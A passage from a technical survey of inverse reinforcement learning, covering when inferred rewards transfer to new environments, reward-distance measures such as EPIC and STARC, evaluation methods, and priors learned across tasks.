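In a second building the wires are crossed, so button 1 leads to room B and button 2 to room A. Under the true reward, button 2 is now worth 1.8, so the agent should press it. Under the shaped reward, button 1 is worth 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 and button 2 is worth nothing. A learner that plans with the shaped reward presses button 1 and loses half the available return.

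The learner errs because it attaches the 1.8 to the button. If the reward can depend on the next state, the 1.8 belongs to the move into room A, whichever button causes it, and the learner chooses correctly in both buildings. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping in this form preserves the agent's preferences under every transition function, provided the discount factor stays the same. But many methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action. The shaping term then has to use the expected potential of the next state in the old environment, which is wrong if the action leads somewhere else in the new one.

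The learner's prior decides which of these rewards it infers. If the agent follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, it presses button 1 71% of the time, and this reveals a single fact about the four unknown rewards:

$$r_1 + 0.9\,r_A - r_2 - 0.9\,r_B = 0.9.$$

| Prior or convention | Inferred reward | Choice after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal widths | 0.25 and −0.25 for the buttons, 0.22 and −0.22 for the rooms | button 1, wrong |
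| Laplace, equal scales | button 1 pays 0.9 more than button 2, rooms pay 0 | button 1, wrong |
| Button 2 and the move to the exit fixed at 0 | 0.9 for button 1 | button 1, wrong |
| Gaussian, rewards for states only | 0.5 for room A, −0.5 for room B | button 2, right |

The Gaussian and Laplace priors favour the button because its reward arrives one step before the room's, so a slightly smaller reward explains the same behaviour. The third row uses the same kind of convention as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, and this works in the new building only if the convention happens to be true of the agent. Lazzati and Metelli's average reward also favours button 1.

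### How far apart the remaining rewards can be

Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the new environment has a different transition function, some rewards that explain the same behaviour have different optimal policies there. Their theorem covers any behaviour model that redistribution does not affect, which includes all three standard ones.

They also measure how different these rewards can be. Their distance measure first removes differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. It ranges from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. Whatever the agent does in the old environment, the largest distance between rewards that explain its behaviour is 1 in the new one.

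Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and lands in the cell to the right or in one of the two diagonal cells beside it, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work similarly. The first reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for the diagonals on that side. The second gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each of those diagonals. Both give the negatives of these values for the matching cells on the left, and 0 for the cells directly above and below. Under either function, the average reward is 1 for trying to move right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so the agent behaves the same way. Once the floor is dry and every move succeeds, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

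The theorem holds even if the two transition functions differ only slightly and in a single state. Suppose an action leads to place A with probability 0.50 in the old environment and 0.51 in the new one, and otherwise to place B. If we add $k$ to the reward for reaching A and subtract $k$ from the reward for reaching B, the action's average reward stays the same in the old environment but changes by $0.02k$ in the new one. In the new environment it rises by 20 when $k = 1000$ and falls by 20 when $k = -1000$, although no demonstration in the old environment could reveal either change to the rewards.

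Skalse and Abate prove the same result for a new discount factor, as long as the agent's actions make some difference to where it goes. When the discount factor changes, even shaping attached to the next state causes errors. Suppose that, in the original building, moving into room A gives a reward of −1.8 and being there gives 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, button 1 is worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.8, as before. At 0.5 it is worth only 0.2, less than the 0.5 for button 2, although button 1 is still the better choice by the true reward. This happens because shaping moves reward earlier or later and adjusts the amount for the old discount factor, so the changes no longer cancel out under a new one. If the new discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, reversing the choice would take a potential of about −89 in room A instead of −2.

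These results describe the worst case, which requires enormous rewards when the environment changes only slightly. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then $k$ in the earlier example cannot exceed 2, and the shift is at most 0.04 each time the agent takes the action. A prior that gives little weight to huge rewards therefore offers protection against small changes in the environment, but it does not help in the crossed-wires example, where no reward was larger than 2.

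Skalse and Abate also consider restricting the set of possible rewards. If each reward function gives reward for only one transition, for example, no two differ by shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. But the restriction helps only if the agent's true reward satisfies it.

### Watching agents in several environments

Another remedy is to collect demonstrations from more than one environment. Suppose a second agent with the same reward works in the rewired building, where it presses button 2 71% of the time. This gives a second equation:

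$$r_1 + 0.9\,r_B - r_2 - 0.9\,r_A = -0.9.$$

Together the two equations imply $r_1 = r_2$ and $r_A - r_B = 1$. With any prior whose support includes such rewards, the learner now chooses the right button in both buildings.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for when this works. They assume that two agents share a reward and follow the maximum causal entropy model in environments with different transition functions, different discount factors, or both. Cao and colleagues' formula leaves $n$ free numbers for each agent, one per state. Since both formulas must give the same reward, the $2n$ unknowns have to satisfy one equation for every state and action. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

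$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Anyone who knows the two environments can check this condition before collecting a single demonstration.

Rolland and colleagues drew random transition functions with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The rank was also high enough for two 100-cell grids that differed only in how often a move went astray, and for two agents with different discount factors in the same grid. When the transition probabilities are estimated, the test needs a safety margin, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix.

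The test always fails if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does. An agent that loves sunshine behaves just like one that doesn't care, because neither can do anything about it. Observing more agents, however many, would not reveal the difference. This ambiguity matters only if the new environment gives the agent some control over its exposure to the weather.

A learner often needs less than the full reward, so Rolland and colleagues also ask when every reward that fits two agents leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. A third agent would add $n$ unknowns to the equations. The first two environments are enough if and only if adding this agent's equations raises the rank by exactly $n$, which means that watching it would determine those $n$ unknowns but add no information about the reward. In the example with the buttons, two agents suffice for any building where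 each button leads to room A or B, but not for one where a button leads straight to the exit. The behaviour of both agents shows that room A is worth 1 more than room B, but neither could skip the rooms, so whether the learner infers that room B is better than no room still depends on the prior.

In a grid with 400 states, where wind pushed the agent an extra step, observing four agents with different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under any other pattern. The reward itself remained ambiguous because the wind changes on its own. A second experiment used an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With two firms, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Those firms faced random shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, yet their behaviour was enough to plan for a firm whose shocks had a standard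 deviation of 0.6.

In the investment model, the team could also identify the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. This assumption is a prior with very small support. Without it, no number of additional firms would have been enough to identify the reward exactly. The three features were the correct ones, so the experiment does not show what happens when the programmer picks the wrong ones.

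### Learning from mistakes in a series of tasks

The methods so far prepare a learner for an environment it has not entered. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner enters one environment after another and receives corrections. A person's general preferences $\theta$ over states stay the same, and each task adds its own known reward. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. When parking a car, for instance, the task reward is for getting into the space, while the general preferences include not boxing in the neighbours.

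Known task rewards can be used to measure how much a person dislikes a state, for example when she gives up a task reward of 0.3 to avoid it. Amin and colleagues prove that two sets of preferences lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the person's preferences quickly. It builds an environment in which she starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known reward to each state and observes where she stays, which shows whether her preference for that state is above or below a threshold. Each demonstration of her full policy therefore halves the range of possible values for every state at once. If preferences lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are.

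A real learner seldom has this freedom. In the other version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause trouble. The learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate preferences and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre, and the learner then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. The volume shrinks every time, but no cut ever removes the candidates close to the truth, so the number of mistakes is at most

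$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown preferences. With 10 preferences and a tolerance of 0.01 this is about 1,570 mistakes. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

The prior enters this method only through its support, which is the initial set of candidates, and through the rule of acting on the centre. Unlike in the earlier examples, its influence fades as mistakes accumulate, because each mistake gives evidence from the environment where the learner must act. The theorem limits the number of mistakes, not the number of tasks. If the same task keeps recurring, the learner discovers nothing more about the preferences but doesn't need to. The approach suits a learner whose mistakes do little harm. The theorem guarantees nothing about the first attempt in a new environment, which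 depends entirely on where the initial centre lies.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A programmer with demonstrations from a single environment can still restrict the form of the reward. In the table above, only the prior that ruled out rewards for pressing buttons led to the right choice. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds this restriction into a method that works with neural networks and unknown transition functions.

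The method alternates between two steps. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and then trains the learner's policy to make the two harder to distinguish. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $f$ is a function the classifier learns. When training succeeds, the classifier can do no better than $D = 1/2$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, the result is the trivial reward that only restates the behaviour.

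Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward $g$ depends only on the state, and the shaping term, built from $h$, accounts for the rest of the learned function. After training, the learner keeps $g$ and discards $h$. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant.

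This guarantee holds only if every state in the environment is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If two state-only rewards explain the same behaviour because they differ by shaping with some potential, the shaping must add the same amount to every action in a given state. With deterministic moves, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from that state must therefore have the same potential. Because every state is linked, the potential is constant across the whole environment, so the shaping only adds a constant to the reward and does not change the optimal behaviour.

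Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for random moves, but linked states are not enough in that case. For example, if every action leads to A or B with equal probability, the two states are linked, but the agent's behaviour cannot show which it prefers. For this case, Rolland and colleagues cite a stricter test from Cao and colleagues, which requires the differences between the actions' transition matrices to have a combined rank of $n-1$. The original building fails both tests because the rooms are linked to each other but not to the exit. A state-only prior is therefore enough to handle the crossed wires, but not to determine whether to skip the rooms.

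The team tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In an environment with 16 states and random transitions, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour under new transitions, while a reward that depended on both state and action did only slightly better than acting at random. In a small maze, the team moved the wall before training the new policy, so that the route to the goal went around the other side. Only the version of the method with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Policies trained on rewards that depended on actions went back along the blocked path.

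A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. The team disabled and shrank two of its legs, so it needed a different gait. When trained on the inferred state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, for an average score of 130.3 over five runs. A policy copied directly from the expert scored −58.8 and did not move forwards. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward was enough to get the robot moving forwards, but with less than half the score. The experiment does not show how much of this gap comes from errors in the inferred reward and how much from the difficulty of training a policy on it.

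Restricting the reward to depend only on state can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. For a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, a reward that depended on state and action led to a score of 1,839.8 in the training environment, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, while a state-only reward led to 891.9. A state-only prior rules out any reward that depends on the action, such as one that penalises energy use.

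### When the behaviour model is wrong as well

All the guarantees above assume that the learner knows how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in this assumption are harmless when the environment stays the same. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if $\beta$ is the only thing it gets wrong. Likewise, a learner that uses the maximum causal entropy model ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in the entropy weight $\alpha$. For a learner that assumes exact optimality, no error in the assumption is harmless.

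A wrong transition function has the same effect as a change of environment, because the learner explains behaviour from one environment as though it came from another. Suppose the learner watches the agent in the original building but believes that the wires are crossed. It sees the agent prefer button 1, which it thinks leads to room B. Using the state-only prior, which gave the right answer earlier, it concludes that the agent prefers room B, and it will go there in the next building even if it has the correct transition function for that building. Restricting the reward to states makes the learner rely more heavily on its transition function.

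Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. An agent with a very weak preference for room A presses the buttons almost equally often, and so does one with a very weak preference for room B. If the agent's preference really is that weak, choosing the wrong room loses little reward. But an agent with a strong preference can behave the same way if it is much noisier than the learner assumes, and then the loss can be large. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without strengthening any of the agent's preferences.

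## How generalisation is tested

Theorems about transfer often assume that the learner knows the agent's whole policy. When the learner has only a handful of demonstrations, researchers have to measure how well the inferred reward works. They can check how well it predicts further demonstrations, how much return the learner loses by acting on it, how well a new policy trained on it performs, and how far it is from the true reward. The same reward can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

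### Predicting withheld demonstrations

The cheapest test sets aside some demonstrations $D'$ and computes the average log-probability of the actions in them:

$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D'} \log \pi_{\hat R}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the policy that the behaviour model predicts for the inferred reward $\hat R$. A learner that keeps its whole posterior instead averages the probability of $D'$ over the posterior and then takes the logarithm. Nobody needs to know the true reward, so the test also works with people.

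However, it can rank rewards in the wrong order. Suppose an agent at a junction chooses between a charger with true reward 2 and an empty bay with true reward 0. The agent follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so it goes to the charger 88% of the time. A loading dock, also with true reward 0, is behind a door that stays locked throughout the demonstrations. In the held-out task the door is open, and the learner trains a new policy on its inferred reward.

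| Inferred reward (charger, bay, dock) | Score on 100 withheld choices, 88 for the charger | True return with the dock open |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), the true reward | −0.37 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 5) | −0.37 | 0 |
| (1.2, 0, 0) | −0.41 | 2 |

Guessing would score −0.69. The reward (2, 0, 5) predicts the withheld choices as well as the true reward does, because none of them involved the dock, but the new policy goes to the dock and earns no reward. The reward (1.2, 0, 0) scores worse because it makes the agent look less reliable than it is, but acting on it loses no reward.

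If the dock had been open during the demonstrations, the score would have exposed the mistake. A reward of 5 there implies that the agent goes to the dock about 95% of the time, and it never went. This check works only if the learner predicts choices by planning with the inferred reward. Methods that learn from comparisons between recorded trajectories add up the rewards along each one, so an error in a place that no trajectory visits does not affect their score, even in the training environment.

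In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has a low error on the data but leads to a policy that loses a lot of true return. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a low worst-case loss of return. However, no fixed error is low enough for every data distribution. For example, if a reward overvalues one place by 100 and that place makes up one in 100,000 of the recorded states, the average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the reward may still go straight to that place.

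### Return lost under the true reward

The expected value difference measures the loss directly:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\hat\pi) = V^{*}_{R^*} - V^{\hat\pi}_{R^*},$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward, $V^*$ is the best possible expected return and $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy. It requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only where they wrote the reward themselves.

Arora and Doshi explain why simpler comparisons do not replace it. The numerical distance between two rewards can be large although they lead to the same behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies agree ignores how much each state matters. A policy that is right in 99 of 100 rooms but turns away from the only door to the goal is 99% accurate and earns nothing. They therefore recommend the inverse learning error,

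$$\mathrm{ILE} = \big\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \big\rVert_p,$$

which compares the values of the agent's policy $\pi_E$ and the learner's policy in every state, both under the true reward. The two measures differ when the agent makes mistakes. A learner that infers the reward perfectly and acts optimally has an EVD of zero but a positive ILE, because it does better than the agent.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the expected value difference (EVD) has no fixed scale. Multiplying the true reward by ten multiplies the EVD by ten, so tasks with large rewards dominate an average over many tasks. To fix the scale, they require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead divide the loss by the difference between the best and worst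 possible returns.

Brown and Niekum also show that comparing behaviour can be badly misleading. Their demonstration came from a simulated driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anything. For each of three policies, they measured how much the frequency of each feature differed from the demonstration, then ranked the policies by their largest difference. A policy that tried to hit other cars ranked above one that avoided all collisions but preferred the right-hand lane. The choice of lane counted for more because some lane feature is active at every moment, whereas collisions are rarer.

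A loss of zero is still weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that she prefers A to C and C to B. The learner correctly goes to A, so its loss is zero. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst choice.

### Training a fresh policy

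Many algorithms train a policy alongside the reward, and the success of that policy does not guarantee that the reward is any good. A stricter test freezes the inferred reward, trains a new policy on it from a random start, and then measures either the true return or how often the new policy reaches the goal. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran this test and divided the new policy's true return by the expert's. Such a ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Returns of 9 and 10 give 90%, but a constant bonus that adds 90 to both gives 99%. Subtracting the return of a random policy removes this effect:

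$$\text{score} = \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

where $J$ is the expected true return.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) inferred rewards for the simulated robot Half-Cheetah from synthetic comparisons between pieces of its trajectories. When they trained the policy that supplied these trajectories for longer between rounds of data collection, it earned more true return, but new policies trained on the resulting reward earned less. They suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good trajectories, so the data contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn. They did not see this trend in their small tabular environments.

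In a maze, Gleave and colleagues found a similar gap for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Policies trained alongside the learned reward scored −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the learned reward scored −27.3 and −30.7.

A new policy can also fail even though the reward was right, because the training algorithm did not find good behaviour. To detect this, researchers should train policies on the true reward with the same algorithm. When Gleave and colleagues did this in a version of the maze with the wall moved, the policies' average return under the true reward was −6.59 over nine runs, compared with −5.04 for policies trained on a reward inferred from comparisons. No policy can have a higher expected return under the true reward than the optimal one, so training on the true reward evidently failed to find it.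 A difference of 1.5 between the returns from two inferred rewards in that maze would therefore be weak evidence that one reward is better.

It also helps to compare the returns of the new policy and the expert under the inferred reward. If the new policy has a lower return than the expert, the training algorithm has failed to optimise that reward. If it has a higher return than the expert under the inferred reward but a low return under the true reward, the problem is the inferred reward.

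Faults in a learned reward commonly arise in states that the data barely cover. One of McKinney and colleagues' environments had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy mostly stayed there, so there was little data about the outer room, and the neural network sometimes gave high rewards to states in it. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the team averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. Where there are no data, a network's reward depends on its architecture and initial weights, which act as an unintended prior. Averaging several networks changes that prior, but it hardly changed the original policy's score.

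The result can also depend on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new policies on repaired rewards in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. The policies were near-optimal in all three, but in glucose monitoring performance deteriorated with much longer training. The paper recommends training for as many steps as the method used when it repaired the reward. This may produce a good policy, but in a test of the reward it hides the fault, because training stops before the policy has learned to exploit the fault.

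### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed to compare an inferred reward with the true one without training any policy. Their distance, EPIC, first removes potential shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving $s$, it has lowered the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms do the same for $s'$ and for constants. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution:

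$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ is at most $16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$. The number $K$ is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. With $K = 10$, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of typical size 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 16, which is more than the return of 10 from receiving a reward of 1 at every step. The guarantee is therefore loose, but low distances coincided with high returns in the maze experiments, even after the wall moved.

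EPIC can miss a fault that lies outside the transitions it covers, just as a test on withheld demonstrations can. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy, lower than for any of the inferred rewards, but 0.397 with transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

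Skalse and colleagues use the transition function of the environment where the learner will act. One of their STARC distances replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big],$$

which is the advantage of action $a$ over some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. This removes shaping and redistribution, and dividing by the length of the resulting vector removes scale:

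$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2.$$

As with Skalse and Abate's measure, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated rewards correspond to vectors at right angles, for which the formula gives about 0.71, although *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives their distance as 0.5. A distance of 0.7 therefore doesn't indicate that two rewards are opposed.

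Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose the courier can either stay at home or take her shortcut and then return home. The shortcut is equally likely to pass the bakery or the park. Taking it earns a reward of 1 under $R_1$ and −1 under $R_2$, and both reward functions also add 10 for passing the bakery and subtract 10 for passing the park. These extra amounts cancel on average, so the shortcut is the better choice under $R_1$ and staying at home is better under $R_2$, and the STARC distance is 1. With equal weight on every transition and a discount factor of 0.9, the EPIC distance is only 0.11, because the large bakery and park terms are the same in both functions and dominate the correlation.

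EPIC deliberately ignores the transition function, so its result is reasonable for a researcher who does not yet know where the learner will act. Under both rewards, the shortcut is better if roadworks send every trip past the bakery, and worse if every trip goes past the park. For a researcher with a particular held-out environment in mind, STARC with that environment's transition function is more suitable.

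In 49,152 comparisons of randomly generated rewards, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for this STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that accounts for which transitions can occur. Random rewards may not have the same kinds of error as inferred ones, though. Changing the norms can also greatly weaken the correlation, which fell to 0.052 for a distance based on EPIC's adjustment.

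Sample-based estimates of the distance between rewards are also unreliable in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct value was 0. The estimates ranked the test rewards in the expected order, so they can still help to choose between rewards, but they cannot bound the loss. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when few transitions are available.

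### How far the test lies from training

Any of these measures can be used with an easy or a hard test. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) classifies generalisation by which part of the decision process changes. It covers policies, but tests of inferred rewards can be ordered in a similar way. Each row below can apply whether the agent keeps the same reward or has a new one.

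| New in the test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The learner predicts behaviour in situations like those it has seen | Which of the rewards that fit is the true one |
| Starting states | The learner can also act in places the agent rarely visited | What happens when routes open or close |
| Layout | The reward does not depend on fixed positions or routes | Features that still occur together |
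| Dynamics | The reward survives this change in what actions do | Outcomes that remain impossible |
| Combinations of known features | The learner has divided the reward well enough between these features | Features it has never seen |
| Features | The prior's guess about the new feature was good enough | Whether it would be for another feature |
| A whole kind of behaviour | The prior left room for this kind | Whether it leaves room for others |

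Brown and Niekum tested new starting states in gridworlds where the agent could start in any of nine cells. With five demonstrations, the learner saw starts from five of the cells, but they measured the loss over all nine. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) tested a new layout by moving the passage in a maze, and new dynamics by crippling a four-legged robot, as did Fu and colleagues.

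A learned reward may produce a good policy in a second environment by luck. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network learned a reward from images of a gridworld. In another gridworld, the network's outputs differed substantially from the true reward. Yet in both gridworlds, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* argues that the learned reward would fail in a world with an object that destroys the goal, because it would attract the agent to that object.

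When a held-out task has new features, the result depends largely on the true reward the experimenter assigns to them. In the coin example, the learner's weight for the new red door stayed at zero. The learner therefore succeeds if the agent is indifferent to red doors and fails if the agent strongly dislikes them, even though the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

Passing a harder test does not guarantee success on an easier one. Fu and colleagues' state-only reward performed better under changed dynamics than a reward that depended on actions, but worse on Half-Cheetah when the environment was unchanged. Researchers therefore need to report results for each kind of test separately.

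### Isolating the effect of the prior

Comparing two whole algorithms rarely shows what the prior contributed, because they usually differ in other ways too. A clean comparison changes only the prior and keeps the same tasks, demonstrations, behaviour model and planner. Choi and Kim did this by comparing a uniform and a Gaussian prior under one likelihood. Even then, the inference algorithm may converge for one prior and not the other, so it is worth repeating the comparison on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Researchers should also tune both priors' settings with equal care, and never on the held-out tasks.

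If the prior comes from other tasks, the basic test compares the learner with one that starts from a broad prior and sees only the new task's demonstrations. Separating the benefit of the extra data from the benefit of the prior's shape also requires a comparison with a simple prior fitted to the same training tasks, as with Choi and Kim's highway drivers.

Tests should also report the loss before the learner sees any demonstration of the new task, when only the prior guides it. Suppose 90% of the agents in the training tasks wanted coins and 10% wanted blue doors, and the learned prior gives the two goals these weights. In the new task, the agent repeatedly chooses between a coin behind a red door and an empty room behind a blue door. The learner then picks a room itself, with a loss of 2 if it picks the wrong one. If new agents come in the same proportions and follow the same Boltzmann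 model as before, the average losses are as follows.

| Choices seen in the new task | Learned prior, all agents | Learned prior, agents that want blue doors | Equal weights, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

In every row, the learned prior is better on average but worse for agents that want blue doors, which is negative transfer. Reporting only the average over all tasks would hide this, as would testing only with ten or more demonstrations.

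Experiments that leave out a kind of task also need to control for the number of training tasks. If a researcher removes all 20 tasks of one kind from a training set of 100 and the learner gets worse on that kind, the cause may be the missing kind or the smaller number of tasks. The right comparison is with a learner trained on 80 tasks that include every kind, with the same number of demonstrations per task.

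Finally, a Bayesian learner states how uncertain it is, and researchers can test whether those statements are calibrated, meaning that claims made with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Brown and Niekum sample rewards from the posterior, compute the policy's EVD under each, and look for the smallest loss $z$ such that

$$P\big(\mathrm{EVD}(\hat\pi, R) \le z \mid D\big) \ge \alpha.$$

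They then add a margin because the number of samples is limited. In 200 random gridworlds, their bound for $\alpha = 0.95$ was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. When the demonstrator took a random action in a fifth of the steps, the bounds were accurate with $\beta$ between 1 and 10 but often too low with $\beta = 50$. Errors from a behaviour model that assumes too reliable a demonstrator can therefore be mistaken for errors from a bad prior.

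Readers can learn little from this experiment about the choice of prior, because Brown and Niekum assumed a uniform prior over the weights and drew the true weights at random from the same set. They left other priors to future work. If the true rewards come from the prior and the behaviour model is right, exact Bayesian inference is automatically calibrated, so researchers have to take the true rewards from another source to test the prior. For example, if 40% of new agents wanted blue doors, the learned prior above would assign the coin a 90% probability before the first demonstration, but only 60% of the agents would want it.

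Researchers should report how narrow a learner's estimates are as well as how well calibrated they are, because a learner that ignores every demonstration and repeats a correct prior is also calibrated. When Brown and Niekum applied their method to policies from an older algorithm, the average bound on the loss fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee 0.94.

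## Priors learned from other tasks

A learner with demonstrations from many tasks can estimate its prior from them, so the programmer does not have to specify one. If most earlier agents wanted coins, for instance, the learner can start a new task expecting the agent to want coins. How much this helps depends on what the earlier tasks reveal about their agents and how the method transfers that information.

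### A prior over priors

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the prior itself as unknown. Each task has its own reward function, and all the reward functions come from a common prior $\psi$. The learner starts with a hyperprior $\eta$, which is a distribution over possible priors. Leaving aside the agents' reliability, which the model also infers, demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$ from $M$ tasks update the hyperprior by Bayes' formula:

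$$P(\psi \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) \propto \eta(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}\int P(D_m\mid R)\,P(R\mid\psi)\,dR.$$

The prior for the next task is then the average of the candidate priors, weighted by this result:

$$P(R_{\text{new}}\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)=\int P(R_{\text{new}}\mid\psi)\,P(\psi\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\,d\psi.$$

Suppose every agent wants either coins or blue doors, and the hyperprior is uniform over the share of agents that want coins. The learner watches ten agents in houses with coins behind doors of various colours until it is sure what each one wants. Nine want coins. The probability that the next agent wants coins is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If 90 out of 100 agents had wanted coins, the probability would be 0.89, which is closer to the observed share of 0.9 because the hyperprior has less influence as tasks accumulate.

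The ambiguity remains if the learner saw all the earlier agents in the training house, where the only coin is behind the blue door. Each demonstration is then equally probable under both goals, so the probability for the next agent stays at 1/2 after any number of tasks. Other tasks can resolve an ambiguity only if some of them distinguish between the explanations that the new demonstrations leave open.

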